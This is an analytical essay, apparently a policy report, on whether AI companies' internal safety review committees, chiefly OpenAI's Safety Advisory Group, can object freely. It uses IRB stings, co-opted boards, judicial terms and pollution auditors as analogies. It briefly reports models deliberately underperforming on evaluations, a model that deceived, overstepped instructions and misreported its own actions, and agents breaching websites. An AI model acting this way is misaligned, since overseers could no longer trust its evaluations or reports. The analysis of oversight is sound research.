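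An advisory committee can matter a great deal to leaders who want to know whether a model is too dangerous, but it matters less to leaders who are hard to convince. If they stop a model only when they are 90% sure that it is too dangerous, even a frank committee persuades them just 16% of the time. If they have already decided to launch, the committee never persuades them. Advisory status is not in itself a flaw, since in Malenko's model it can be best to have one director make the whole decision and the others report to that director. The director who decides should preferably care little about agreeing with the rest.

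An objection can make a decision riskier for leadership even after they overrule it. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may find the objection if it reviews the decision, and if the model then causes harm, a written warning makes it hard for anyone to claim they didn't know about the risk. But this requires someone to write the objection down, which OpenAI's framework does not require, and someone with power to read it. The risk of a damaging record also gives managers a reason to settle disagreements in conversation instead of in writing. OpenAI does not publish how often leadership rejects the SAG's recommendations. If leadership never rejects them, that could mean it listens carefully, or that the group avoids recommending anything leadership would refuse.

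### Objections under people's own names

AI company staff sometimes speak up in public. On 28 July 2026, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed it.

Not all of them gave their names. A copy of the launch-day list posted by a GitHub user (akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*) has 330 signatories from OpenAI, of whom 58 (18%) are anonymous, compared with 26% at the other companies. Some who signed by name were blunt. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Fear of being seen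 to worry about AI plainly did not stop these people from speaking.

But signing was hardly an act of defiance at OpenAI, where the chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety all signed. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, though he argued in an interview published the same day that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. According to Axios (2026), he later told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. Even so, about one in six OpenAI signatories withheld their names. They may simply have wanted privacy, but their choice suggests that support from senior leaders does not make everyone comfortable signing publicly.

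Signing the petition was also much easier than objecting in a small committee. Signatories joined hundreds of colleagues in asking for a government policy that might slow every company equally. A SAG member who objects to a launch may be alone, and is asking colleagues to delay their own work while competitors carry on. The petition does support the idea that following senior people's lead makes a group more cautious when those people are publicly worried. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. A reviewer who knows that the head of safety shares a worry has less reason to hide it.

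Staff objections have also changed a decision inside OpenAI. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), an October Semafor report, draws on internal Slack messages. It begins on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post on AI policy and politics for employees. By Lovely's account, employees made the president, Greg Brockman, back down. Slack normally puts a name beside each message, so this is decent evidence that OpenAI staff can openly disagree with a very senior colleague and win.

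The dispute is weaker evidence about risk review. It was about politics, on which any employee can have an opinion, and a company can revise its political position without delaying a product. Many people could also read the messages and join in. A SAG member who has doubts about secret test results cannot appeal to the whole company for support, and may be the only person in the room who understands the problem.

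The three fired researchers believe that OpenAI used to handle open disagreement well. "We could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", they wrote on 8 October in their letter to the SSC, the SAG and a third advisory body. Their defence is that they followed the old norms, so they have an interest in describing those norms as generous, but their account is still evidence that named disagreement was normal at OpenAI. They also wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI replied that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. All three had signed the petition by name about two months earlier, and nothing in either side's account suggests that this counted against them. If the researchers are right about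 their former colleagues' fear, people at a company can go from objecting freely to hesitating within a week, even if its voting rules stay the same.

### Where the disagreement is about facts

Much of the dispute comes down to questions that evidence could answer:

1. When a committee approves nearly everything, is it lenient, or did staff fix the problems before the vote?
2. Do members whom the person under review picked judge more leniently than equally expert outsiders?
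3. Do pay and the risk of losing a job buy agreement, or mostly effort?
4. Do people object less when colleagues can see their votes, and does better preparation make up for it?
5. When staff at an AI company give answers that imply danger, how do their superiors respond?
6. Which procedures bring out an objection that only one or two members hold, and does it then change the decision?

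## Does a high approval rate show that review is tilted?

A committee that approves 95 of every 100 models could be excellent or close to useless, depending on how many of the 100 were dangerous. Nobody can work out that number from the approval rate.

| | A approves | A refuses | B approves | B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe models | 94 | 0 | 79 | 1 |
| Unsafe models | 1 | 5 | 16 | 4 |

Committee A stops five of its six unsafe models, while committee B stops only four of its twenty. The figure to look for is the share of unsafe models that a committee approves: 17% for A and 80% for B. Let *s* be the share of models that are safe, *a* the share of safe models that the committee approves, and *m* the share of unsafe models that it approves. Then:

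approval rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *m*

Someone who knows only the approval rate has one equation and three unknowns.

A high *m* means that the review is failing to stop dangerous models, but the cause may be poor information rather than a tilt. If 80% of models are safe and the members cannot tell which, they will make the fewest mistakes by approving everything. All their mistakes will then be approvals, even if nobody feels pressure. Detecting a tilt would also require the members' anonymous, fully informed verdicts on the same models.

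### What happens before the vote

Suppose 100 models arrive for review and 20 have a serious fault. The committee finds 16 of the faults and sends those models back. The developers repair 12 and withdraw the other four. The committee then votes on the remaining 96 models and approves them all, including the four whose faults it missed. It caught 80% of the faults, but its approval rate is 100%, the same as if it had approved every model without reading the reports.

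A strict committee can have a higher approval rate than a lax one, because developers who expect hard questions fix problems before they submit a model and may not submit a doubtful one at all.

How often company boards appear to challenge the chief executive depends on what is counted. For *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach read the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 3.3% of the issues they discussed, and on 99% of issues they had only one option to consider. But in 63% of meetings, the directors asked for more information or an update, took an initiative of their own, or did not vote in line with the chief executive.

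These boards look passive in their decisions, but fairly active if one counts meetings. The meeting count is lenient because it includes requests for updates, which take little courage. Most of the issues were ordinary business, such as budgets and appointments, where a chief executive usually knows best, so the 3.3% disagreement rate is a poor guide to how often a safety committee should refuse.

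Medical research is a closer comparison, because an institutional review board (IRB) has to approve a study on human subjects before it starts. An IRB can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. Many objections can lead to required changes instead of a refusal. An IRB that requires changes to half of the studies it reviews and refuses none has the same refusal rate as one that approves every study without reading it.

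*An Overseer of Trials in Medicine Draws Fire* (Meier, 2009) reports figures from a congressional hearing showing that Coast, a commercial IRB, reviewed 356 proposals in five years and rejected one, or 0.3%. If 1% of the proposals were unacceptable and Coast got none of them repaired, it caught a little over a quarter of the bad ones. If 10% were unacceptable, it caught about 3% of them. If the other 355 proposals were all sound, it made no mistakes.

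Knowing how often other IRBs refused similar proposals would help, but companies with weak studies may seek out lenient reviewers, so two IRBs with different refusal rates may have received different mixes of studies. The cleanest comparison is to send the same bad study to several IRBs, which the US government has done.

### The device that did not exist

In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, made up a medical device company and a surgical gel called Adhesiabloc for an investigation requested by a House subcommittee. BioWorld reported that the subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, wanted to know whether institutional review boards (IRBs) were rubber-stamping studies and whether researchers were picking whichever board approved their studies quickly and cheaply.

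The investigators designed the fake study to be dangerous. Surgeons were to pour a litre of the gel, Adhesiabloc, into women's abdomens after operations. According to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, the investigators modelled the gel on a real product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had earlier taken off sale. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), the GAO's testimony to Congress, adds that the gel matched several of the FDA's published examples of a "significant risk" device. The investigators invented its specifications, gave it no proven test history and deliberately left parts of the study plan vague. They also forged a CV and a medical licence for the researcher.

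They sent the plan to three independent IRBs, which are outside the universities and hospitals that do the research. They found these IRBs online and picked them for their light initial paperwork. All correspondence was by email or fax, so nobody at the IRBs met or spoke to the applicants during the review.

Coast approved the study after minor edits. According to the meeting minutes, members thought it was "probably very safe" and voted for it unanimously. The investigators had told Coast that the FDA had cleared the device for sale. Coast did not check this claim, although a search of the FDA's online database would have turned up no such clearance.

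The other two IRBs were Argus, in Arizona, and Fox, in Illinois. One noticed that the plan referred to previous animal tests and asked for the results, which did not exist. An employee there later called the plan "awful" and "junk". The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would mark incisions. Its members voted unanimously to reject the study, which one called the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

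Two committees reached opposite verdicts on the same device, each unanimously, so a unanimous vote does not guarantee that a committee is right.

The IRB that asked for the animal results also shows how a refusal can go uncounted. Kutz reports a rejection vote at only one of the two IRBs. Both asked such thorough questions that the investigators concluded they lacked the expertise to answer them. A real company might then have quietly withdrawn, and the IRB might have stopped a dangerous study without recording a refusal.

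The GAO also tested the companies that seek review, by setting up a fake IRB with a website and a mailbox and advertising "Fast Approval!". A real company sent in its plans for adding a clinic to a trial of invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. An AI company doesn't need to shop around for a board, because it appoints its own committee.

Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, accused the government of fraud and told the hearing he could not imagine why anyone would design a fake trial. Coast also said it had caught the deception itself. According to its account in CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*, it discovered on 6 March 2009 that the study plan was fraudulent. It had approved the study months earlier. In April Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to halt enrolment of new subjects in existing ones. It then closed, according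 to Koustas's *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (2009).

### How much a planted case can prove

The Adhesiabloc test is better evidence than Coast's 355 other approvals because the investigators designed the study to be unacceptable, so any approval was a mistake. They also sent it to three IRBs, which weakens the usual excuse for a high approval rate, that the committee happened to receive good proposals.

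Dueber's complaint still has some force, because a committee has to take most documents on trust. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could not easily detect a forged test result either. The three IRBs may also have had different information, since Kutz mentions the false FDA clearance only in connection with Coast. A committee that believed the claim would have had some reason to be less cautious. But Coast could have checked it in the FDA's database, and a liter of an untested gel should have raised questions anyway.

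The test also covered only three IRBs. With one approval out of three, the standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying failure rate runs from about 1% to 91%. The GAO also chose IRBs with light paperwork rather than sampling at random. The result proves that an IRB could approve a terrible study, but it can't be used to estimate how many would.

A larger test could measure how often a single committee approves unacceptable proposals. The committee would have to refuse 29 planted ones in a row to show with 95% confidence that it approves fewer than one in ten. That is a lot for an AI company, given that David Robinson, whose resignation essay criticised OpenAI's culture, oversaw the safety reports for only 12 frontier launches while he was there.

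An AI company could test its reviewers by inserting a known flaw into an old safeguards report, such as an evaluation that staff ran with the wrong settings. It could not invent a whole model, because the reviewers would know that the model did not exist. The SAG's members could agree to the test in advance without knowing which reports staff had altered. They might then read every report more suspiciously, which would be good for safety but would make the test overstate how well the committee had reviewed reports before.

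Planted flaws detect carelessness better than they detect pressure. Nothing in Kutz's account suggests that anyone at Coast hid doubts. The members seem to have believed the gel was safe, so a secret ballot would probably have given the same result. At an AI company, a member who suspects that a report was planted may also object more freely, because no real launch depends on it. To measure pressure, the company would have to collect each member's private verdict before the meeting and compare it with what the member said in front of colleagues.

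The test also showed that payment by the applicant does not guarantee approval, since all three IRBs were commercial firms and two of them rejected the study. Coast's revenue had more than doubled in four years, to $9.3 million in 2008, but this growth is only weak evidence that it won clients by being lenient.

In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the GAO reported that independent IRBs' share of reviews of research on experimental drugs and biological products rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Federal agencies inspected relatively few IRBs each year and had not assessed how well IRBs protected people. The GAO recommended that they look for ways to measure this. Fourteen years after Adhesiabloc, the regulators still lacked an equivalent of *m*, the share of dangerous proposals that get through.

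### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made two prominent decisions about its most capable models in September 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra despite the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity, and it decided not to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Two decisions are too few to calculate an approval rate, but they show how little an outsider can learn about a committee from the company's release decisions.

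OpenAI moved quickly once it suspected how capable Astra was. The warning of 7 August was based on tests from the previous few days, and OpenAI wrote that it had reached its conclusion "last night". Some of Astra's training had already stopped for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August, after setting new security requirements.

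On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company would not give a launch date that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), but it released the model two days later. A small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions first. OpenAI also warned that its new monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

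An IRB would call this approval with required changes. OpenAI accepted delays, restricted access and some annoyance to customers, none of which would show up in an approval rate. These changes make it hard to call the review a rubber stamp, but they could still have been too small. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, acknowledges that testers could get Astra to deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. If the committee knew this, it had to decide how far to trust the reassuring results, and outsiders cannot see how it decided.

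The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is simpler because OpenAI did not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Citing Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models and was more likely to overstep its instructions to finish a task. Kobie (2026) adds in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model reportedly failed to tell people about things it had or had not done.

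Anyone who argues that internal review is too lenient has to account for OpenAI's decision to hold off on releasing the model. The decision may even have been close. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's judgement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain spoke of a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and making it too lazy to push through difficulties. OpenAI could have used that trade-off as an excuse to launch, but it did not.

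However, the timing made caution easier. Kobie describes several incidents that OpenAI had recently admitted, including agents breaching an Australian health statistics site and US government websites, so another failure would have been especially embarrassing. OpenAI was also giving up only an update while the previous Astra stayed on the market, so it lost less than it would have by cancelling a flagship. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI can reject a release, but weaker evidence that it would reject a bigger one when there had been no recent incidents.

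It is harder to establish what the SAG contributed to any of these decisions.

| Decision | Announced in 2026 | Who decided | The SAG's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical ability in Astra cannot be ruled out | 7 August | OpenAI, no group named | Not established |
| Astra is Critical | 1 September | OpenAI, no group named | Not established, though the framework gives the SAG this task |
| Astra's safeguards are sufficient for launch | 1 September | OpenAI leadership | Made a recommendation, apparently in favour; any vote is not public |
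| GPT-6.1 Astra will not be released | 28 September | OpenAI, no group named | Not established |

GPT-6.1 could have been stopped in several ways. The SAG may have recommended against release and leadership agreed. Leadership may have decided independently. Jain's staff may have withdrawn the model before the SAG considered it. The model may also have failed a test with a preset pass mark, since OpenAI now has alignment tests that can block a model from internal use. Only the first would show the SAG itself opposing a release. If staff withdrew the model early, GPT-6.1 would have gone unreleased even if the SAG had approved every model it reviewed.

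Jackson gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit for what looked like a unilateral decision, but objects that a private company should not make it. That objection would apply even if the SAG were perfectly frank, because it is about who should have the authority to decide.

### When a company goes around its reviewers

A committee cannot stop a model that it never reviews. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases. In *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (The New York Times, June 2024), Kevin Roose reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing the unreleased GPT-4 in India in 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 there, but later confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version before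 the board reviewed them.

The tests were limited, and nobody has shown that they hurt anyone. But they are a documented case of an AI company going ahead without its safety committee. The public learned of it more than a year later, from a former employee of the other company.

Reviewers can be overruled, as they were at Coast. After an inspection in 2008, the FDA found that Coast had let an unqualified person approve an advertisement recruiting subjects for a real study. Meier reports that qualified reviewers working for Coast had already found the advertisement unacceptable.

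Neither episode would have lowered a committee's approval rate. The Bing tests went ahead before there was any decision to count, and Coast's advertisement would have counted as an approval.

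## Does choosing members by invitation change the verdict?

A company does not need to bypass reviewers who already agree with it. Choosing members by invitation could produce such reviewers, either because whoever sends the invitations picks people who agree or because people who disagree decline or resign. Invited members who disagree could also keep quiet because they feel grateful for the seat or want another term.

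All of these look the same from outside, because in each case the committee rarely objects. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know what members thought before they joined, or how the same member behaves after their relationship with whoever appointed them changes.

| How invitation could matter | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The appointer picks people who agree | Before joining, members were more lenient than equally qualified people whom the appointer passed over |
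| People who disagree decline or leave | Refusals and resignations come mostly from the more cautious |
| Members feel indebted | The same member objects more after the appointer leaves |
| Members want another term | The same member objects more once reappointment is impossible |

Nobody has published evidence on whether choosing members by invitation changes the verdicts of an AI company's risk review committee. The closest comparisons are company boards, where chief executives often influence the choice of the directors who supervise them, and international courts, where governments appoint judges who rule on what governments do.

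### Picking people who agree

Some stock analysts later join the board of a company they have rated. *Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) compared the recommendations of these future directors with those of other analysts. The future directors gave a "buy" or "strong buy" in 82.0% of their recommendations, compared with 56.9% for the other analysts. They had also performed relatively poorly as analysts, so the boards were not simply hiring the best judges of the company.

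Gratitude for the seat cannot explain the 25-point gap, because the analysts made their recommendations before they were given seats. Some of the gap might come from analysts who were favorable because they hoped for a seat. Pessimists may also turn down companies they think are badly run. The gap therefore probably reflects a combination of the company's choice of analysts, the analysts' choice of company and some flattery.

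The result also depends on who has more power over the choice. Westphal and Zajac (1995), in *Who Shall Govern?*, followed 413 large American companies from 1986 to 1991. New directors tended to be demographically similar to the chief executive when the chief executive was more powerful than the board, and to the existing directors when the board was more powerful. Chief executives whose boards were more like them later got more generous pay contracts.

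People with similar backgrounds can still disagree widely, so this is only indirect evidence about opinions. But the finding on powerful boards counts against letting a committee choose its own new members. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust uses that method, which protects it from the chief executive's preferences but not from the trustees' own.

A chief executive's formal involvement in the search also seems to matter. In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, Shivdasani and Yermack found that companies appointed fewer independent outsiders and more outsiders with conflicts of interest when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or no such committee existed. Share prices also reacted less favourably to a new independent director if the chief executive had been involved, which suggests that investors doubted the director's independence. According to *External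 Networking*, powerful chief executives were also more likely to get new directors they already had ties to.

### What happens on co-opted boards

In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) studied how co-opted directors behave once they are on the board. They measured co-option as the share of directors who joined after the current chief executive took office, so a board of ten with four such directors scores 0.4. The average was 0.47 across about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies between 1996 and 2010.

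The measure is crude because it does not record who proposed a director. A director whom hostile shareholders forced on the chief executive would count as co-opted. But it is easy to calculate for thousands of boards, which is why other researchers have adopted it.

| Outcome | With co-option 0.32 higher (one standard deviation) | In a test based on a 2002 rule change |
|---|---|---|
| Link between poor share returns and the chief executive's dismissal | About two thirds weaker | Same direction, but only weakly significant |
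| Chief executive's annual pay | 7% higher, or about $345,000 | Same direction, and clearly significant |
| Capital investment, as a share of assets | 3% higher | Same direction, but could easily be chance |

For the dismissal figure, the researchers counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, because companies often describe a firing as a resignation. The figure measures how strongly dismissal depends on returns, not how often it happens. At average returns, the same regression links more co-option with more departures. That may be because co-option restarts at zero under each new chief executive and tends to be highest just before one leaves.

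Directors usually count as independent if they are neither employees nor closely tied to the company. Such directors made up 69% of the average board, but about half of them had joined under the current chief executive, and boards with more independent directors who had joined this way were also lenient. Boards with more independent directors who had joined earlier paid chief executives less and were quicker to dismiss them after bad returns. An outsider on a risk review committee may therefore be no stricter than an employee if the same chief executive invited both.

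None of this proves that co-option causes leniency. A successful chief executive stays longer, sees more directors join and earns more, so co-option and pay would rise together even if every director were strict. Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself in other years and adjusted for performance and length of service, but something that changes within a company, such as the chief executive's reputation, could still affect both co-option and pay.

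They therefore used a 2002 rule change, when the two main American stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short added new ones, who joined under the sitting chief executive, so a reform meant to make boards more independent also made them more co-opted. That increase had little to do with how good any particular chief executive was. Other reforms arrived at about the same time, and the researchers subtracted their effect by looking at companies that already met the rule. This works only if those reforms affected both groups alike.

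The pay result held up best under this test. The investment result is the most relevant of the three to AI, because approving a project the chief executive wants is the closest thing a board does to approving a model. However, the evidence for a causal effect is weakest for investment.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members are appointed by leadership, would score 1 on this measure, about twice the average board's score. That score is a poor basis for predictions about the SAG because its members, unlike company directors, cannot dismiss the chief executive. The evidence also differs. No agreed test shows what a chief executive deserves to earn, whereas a reviewer who ignores a failed safety test has to explain that to colleagues who have read the same report.

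### When closeness to management helps

Nguyen, Vu and Yin (2021), in *The bright side of co-opted boards*, used the same measure on 1,709 American companies. They found that one more co-opted director at a typical company was associated with 0.19 more patents a year, and with patents that were cited more often. The effect came mainly from co-opted directors who were formally independent. The researchers attribute it to managers taking more worthwhile risks when they trust the board not to fire them for a failure.

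Tolerance of failure is a good argument for having friendly directors at a company whose failed experiments harm only its shareholders. It doesn't justify having friendly reviewers for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because their committee is not supposed to tolerate failure.

A stronger defence of insiders is that they know more. Bowen's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* studies the same 2002 rules. Some companies had to replace directors to comply, while others could keep the same people because the new definition reclassified them as independent. Companies fell into these two groups effectively at random. Those that kept their directors did significantly better, and the share of their investment going to research and acquisitions was 28.3% higher. Bowen concludes that the replaced insiders had valuable knowledge of the company.

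The companies that had to change their boards brought in new directors under sitting chief executives, so by Coles and colleagues' measure they also became more co-opted. They may have done worse because they lost knowledge, because they gained directors who owed the chief executive their seats, or both. Either way, replacing insiders with outsiders invited by the same chief executive looks like a poor remedy.

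Friendship may also make advice easier to give. Westphal (1999), in *Collaboration in the boardroom*, found that social ties between directors and the chief executive can increase the board's involvement and the company's performance, because the two sides consult each other more often. This matters for a group like the SAG, which can only advise. A chief executive may take a warning more seriously from a trusted colleague than from a stranger, if the colleague is willing to give it.

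### Whether members feel indebted

China requires listed companies to disclose when a director dissents, so researchers can study how individual directors behave. Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that independent directors were more likely to dissent once the board chair who had appointed them had left. Dissent was also concentrated in the 60 days before either the chair or the director left. Those periods made up 4% of a director's average time on the board but contained 27% of the dissent, so dissent was about nine times as frequent then as at other times. In the published version (2015), they attribute directors' usual silence to feeling indebted for their seats.

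This is the best evidence that gratitude matters, but there are other possible explanations. A chair may have picked a director who shared the chair's views, and that director will disagree more with a successor who has different ones. Directors who dissent just before they leave may also be leaving because they disagree. Yang's *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* describes Chinese directors objecting to proposals on financial reporting and then resigning. And a chair who is about to go may be leaving a company in trouble, where there is more to object to. Ma and Khanna adjusted for the characteristics of companies and boards, which addresses some of these possibilities but probably not all.

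In a summary of their research, Khanna and Ma also warn against extending the result to other countries. They suspect that Chinese directors dissent less than others would, because a board that must publish any dissent works harder to settle the matter beforehand. An AI company publishes nothing about its reviewers' votes, so it has less reason to settle disagreements before the meeting, and outsiders can't see whether it did.

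### One-year terms and single long terms

A member who needs reappointment has a reason to please whoever appoints them, even if they feel no gratitude. The European Court of Human Rights is a good test of this because it switched from renewable terms to a single nine-year term in 2010, and the change applied immediately to judges already serving. Each member state has one judge on the court, who also sits in cases against that state.

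*Shaping the Bench* (Hermansen and Naurin, 2023) reports Øyvind Stiansen's finding that judges deferred to their home states significantly less after the reform. Governments could not have achieved this by choosing different judges, because the rule changed for people already on the bench. *Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) finds the same shift in the arguments judges made in their separate opinions. After the reform, more opinions criticised the state that had appointed the judge and fewer defended it.

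Governments can reward judges in ways other than reappointment. Stiansen points out in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights* that loyal judges may get other appointments later. In *Reinforcement of the independence of the European Court of Human Rights* (2014), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe also doubted that the nine-year term had removed all of the governments' leverage.

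That limit is much more serious at an AI company. A judge on a single term no longer depends on the government for a job, but a SAG member on a single nine-year term would still be an employee, with a manager and hopes of promotion. A place on a review committee may also feel like extra work, unlike a place on an international court, which is the peak of a legal career, and few people would compromise their judgement to keep it.

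Short terms can change a committee's makeup even if no member gives in to pressure. Suppose leadership renews members every year, reappointing 90% of those who usually approve and 70% of those who often object. If a committee starts with equal numbers of each, frequent objectors would make up 32% of the original members still serving after three renewals, and 22% after five. With a single long term, the split would stay even. These percentages are invented, but a mild preference for agreeable colleagues at each renewal is enough to produce the effect.

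An appointer can replace members for their views without seeing their votes. The Court of Justice of the European Union keeps its judges' votes secret and gives them renewable six-year terms. Hermansen and Naurin studied all 248 occasions between 1952 and 2020 when a judge could have been reappointed. Judges were significantly less likely to keep their seats if the national government that appointed them had been replaced by one with different political views. The new governments replaced judges for their presumed views. A chief executive who works with the reviewers every week will know their views much better than a government knows its judge's.

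Hermansen and Naurin also found that governments were more likely to keep judges who had held influential positions, where the court awarded those positions selectively, because such judges could do more for them. They therefore dispute the usual view that renewable terms reduce independence. By analogy, leadership might keep a reviewer who objects often if everyone respects that reviewer's work.

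Career ambition can even encourage dissent. Jiang and Wan examined how independent directors of Chinese companies voted between 2004 and 2012 and found that those with more at stake in their careers dissented more and later got more seats on other boards. Ma and Khanna, however, had found that directors who dissented were more likely to drop out of the market for board seats altogether. The disagreement is unresolved, but either way, other companies decided whether a director got another seat, whereas a SAG member's next term is up to the leadership whose plans the member has just reviewed.

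A single long term could also leave the company with a poorly chosen member for years, in a field where expertise goes out of date quickly. A non-renewable three-year term might be a sensible compromise, though no study of AI committees has tested one.

### Google's council of 2019

In 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would advise it on AI ethics. The council was supposed to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. As Schuett and colleagues recount, two appointments were controversial, and employees started petitions to remove those members. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google shut it down a week after announcing it.

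Google's employees objected by petition, after the names were public. If Google had shown staff a list of candidates first, it might have learned of the problem while the list was still easy to change. Schuett and colleagues similarly conclude that a company should have the first members chosen by people with enough time and expertise, often a committee set up for the purpose.

We can learn little about leniency from the episode, because the council never had the chance to be lenient. The dispute was over who two of the members were, and Google had evidently not chosen only people its staff would like. Consulting staff would also have introduced its own bias, because candidates who can survive a staff petition are not necessarily the ones who would be hardest on a product the staff built.

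Acquisti chose to leave Google's council, as members of Axon's ethics board did, and both committees lost critics. Google closed the council, so nobody found out how it would have judged without him.

### Do reviewers share the doubts of other staff?

Many critics still work at the companies they criticise. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. The debates also covered whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

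This weakens the claim that the strongest objectors are unavailable because they have quit or never applied. A chief executive at either company who wanted a severe critic on a review committee could apparently find one among current employees.

The report does not establish how common these doubts are. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and people who share a worry with a reporter are more likely to hold it than their colleagues are. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. In the replies Axios quoted, neither company disputed that staff have doubts.

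No public data can show whether review committee members hold the same range of views as other staff. They could easily be less worried, if leadership prefers people who think the problems are fixable. They could also be more worried, because safety specialists are obvious candidates for the job and have seen the worst test results.

Even if one committee's opinions leaked, they would not show whether choosing members by invitation had changed the verdict, because a randomly chosen committee could also lack doubters. If 30% of staff doubted that a model could be released safely, a committee of seven drawn at random would contain no doubters 8% of the time. If 10% did, it would contain none 48% of the time. A company could learn more by asking staff and reviewers the same question anonymously before each major release and combining the answers over several years. It would have to pool the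 reviewers' answers before showing them to leadership, who could otherwise easily guess which of the seven reviewers was worried.

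## Do pay and the risk of losing a job buy agreement?

If leadership can guess which reviewer is worried, it matters what that reviewer could lose. A high salary doesn't necessarily favour approval if the reviewer receives it regardless of the verdict. Its influence depends more on who pays it, whether it rises when the company releases a model, and how much less the reviewer would earn after leaving.

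Suppose two reviewers each expect $500,000 from the company this year. One receives a fixed fee. The other receives shares that will be worth $550,000 if the company releases its new model on time and $450,000 if it delays, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A delay leaves the first reviewer's pay unchanged but lowers the second's by $100,000. If a single vote has a 28% chance of deciding the outcome, as in the earlier seven-member example, voting to delay costs the second reviewer $28,000 on average.

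Shares give a reviewer too little reason to be careful, even though shareholders also lose money in a disaster. If a disaster would make the shares worthless, the second reviewer would still gain on average from a release if the chance of disaster was below 18%, since 82% of $550,000 is about $450,000. That is far more risk than anyone should accept from a model that might kill thousands of people.

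The fixed fee also gives the first reviewer some reason to agree, because the company can stop paying it. If objecting raises the reviewer's chance of dismissal by five percentage points, and the next-best job pays $200,000 a year less for three years, an objection costs the reviewer $30,000 on average, about as much as the second reviewer would lose on shares by objecting. Most reviewers at an AI company have both a salary and shares, so they face both pressures.

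### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must have an auditor measure their emissions in three seasons each year and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. The best experiment on whether this kind of arrangement corrupts a reviewer is *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers changed the arrangement for half of the factories and kept it the same for the rest.

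Under the old rules, an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of them, four things changed:

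1. The researchers assigned the auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
4. In the second year, accuracy determined the fee. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others 40,000 or 35,000.

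Near the end of the second year, the engineers repeated readings at both groups of factories so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains.

| | Factory chose and paid its auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed the factory within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
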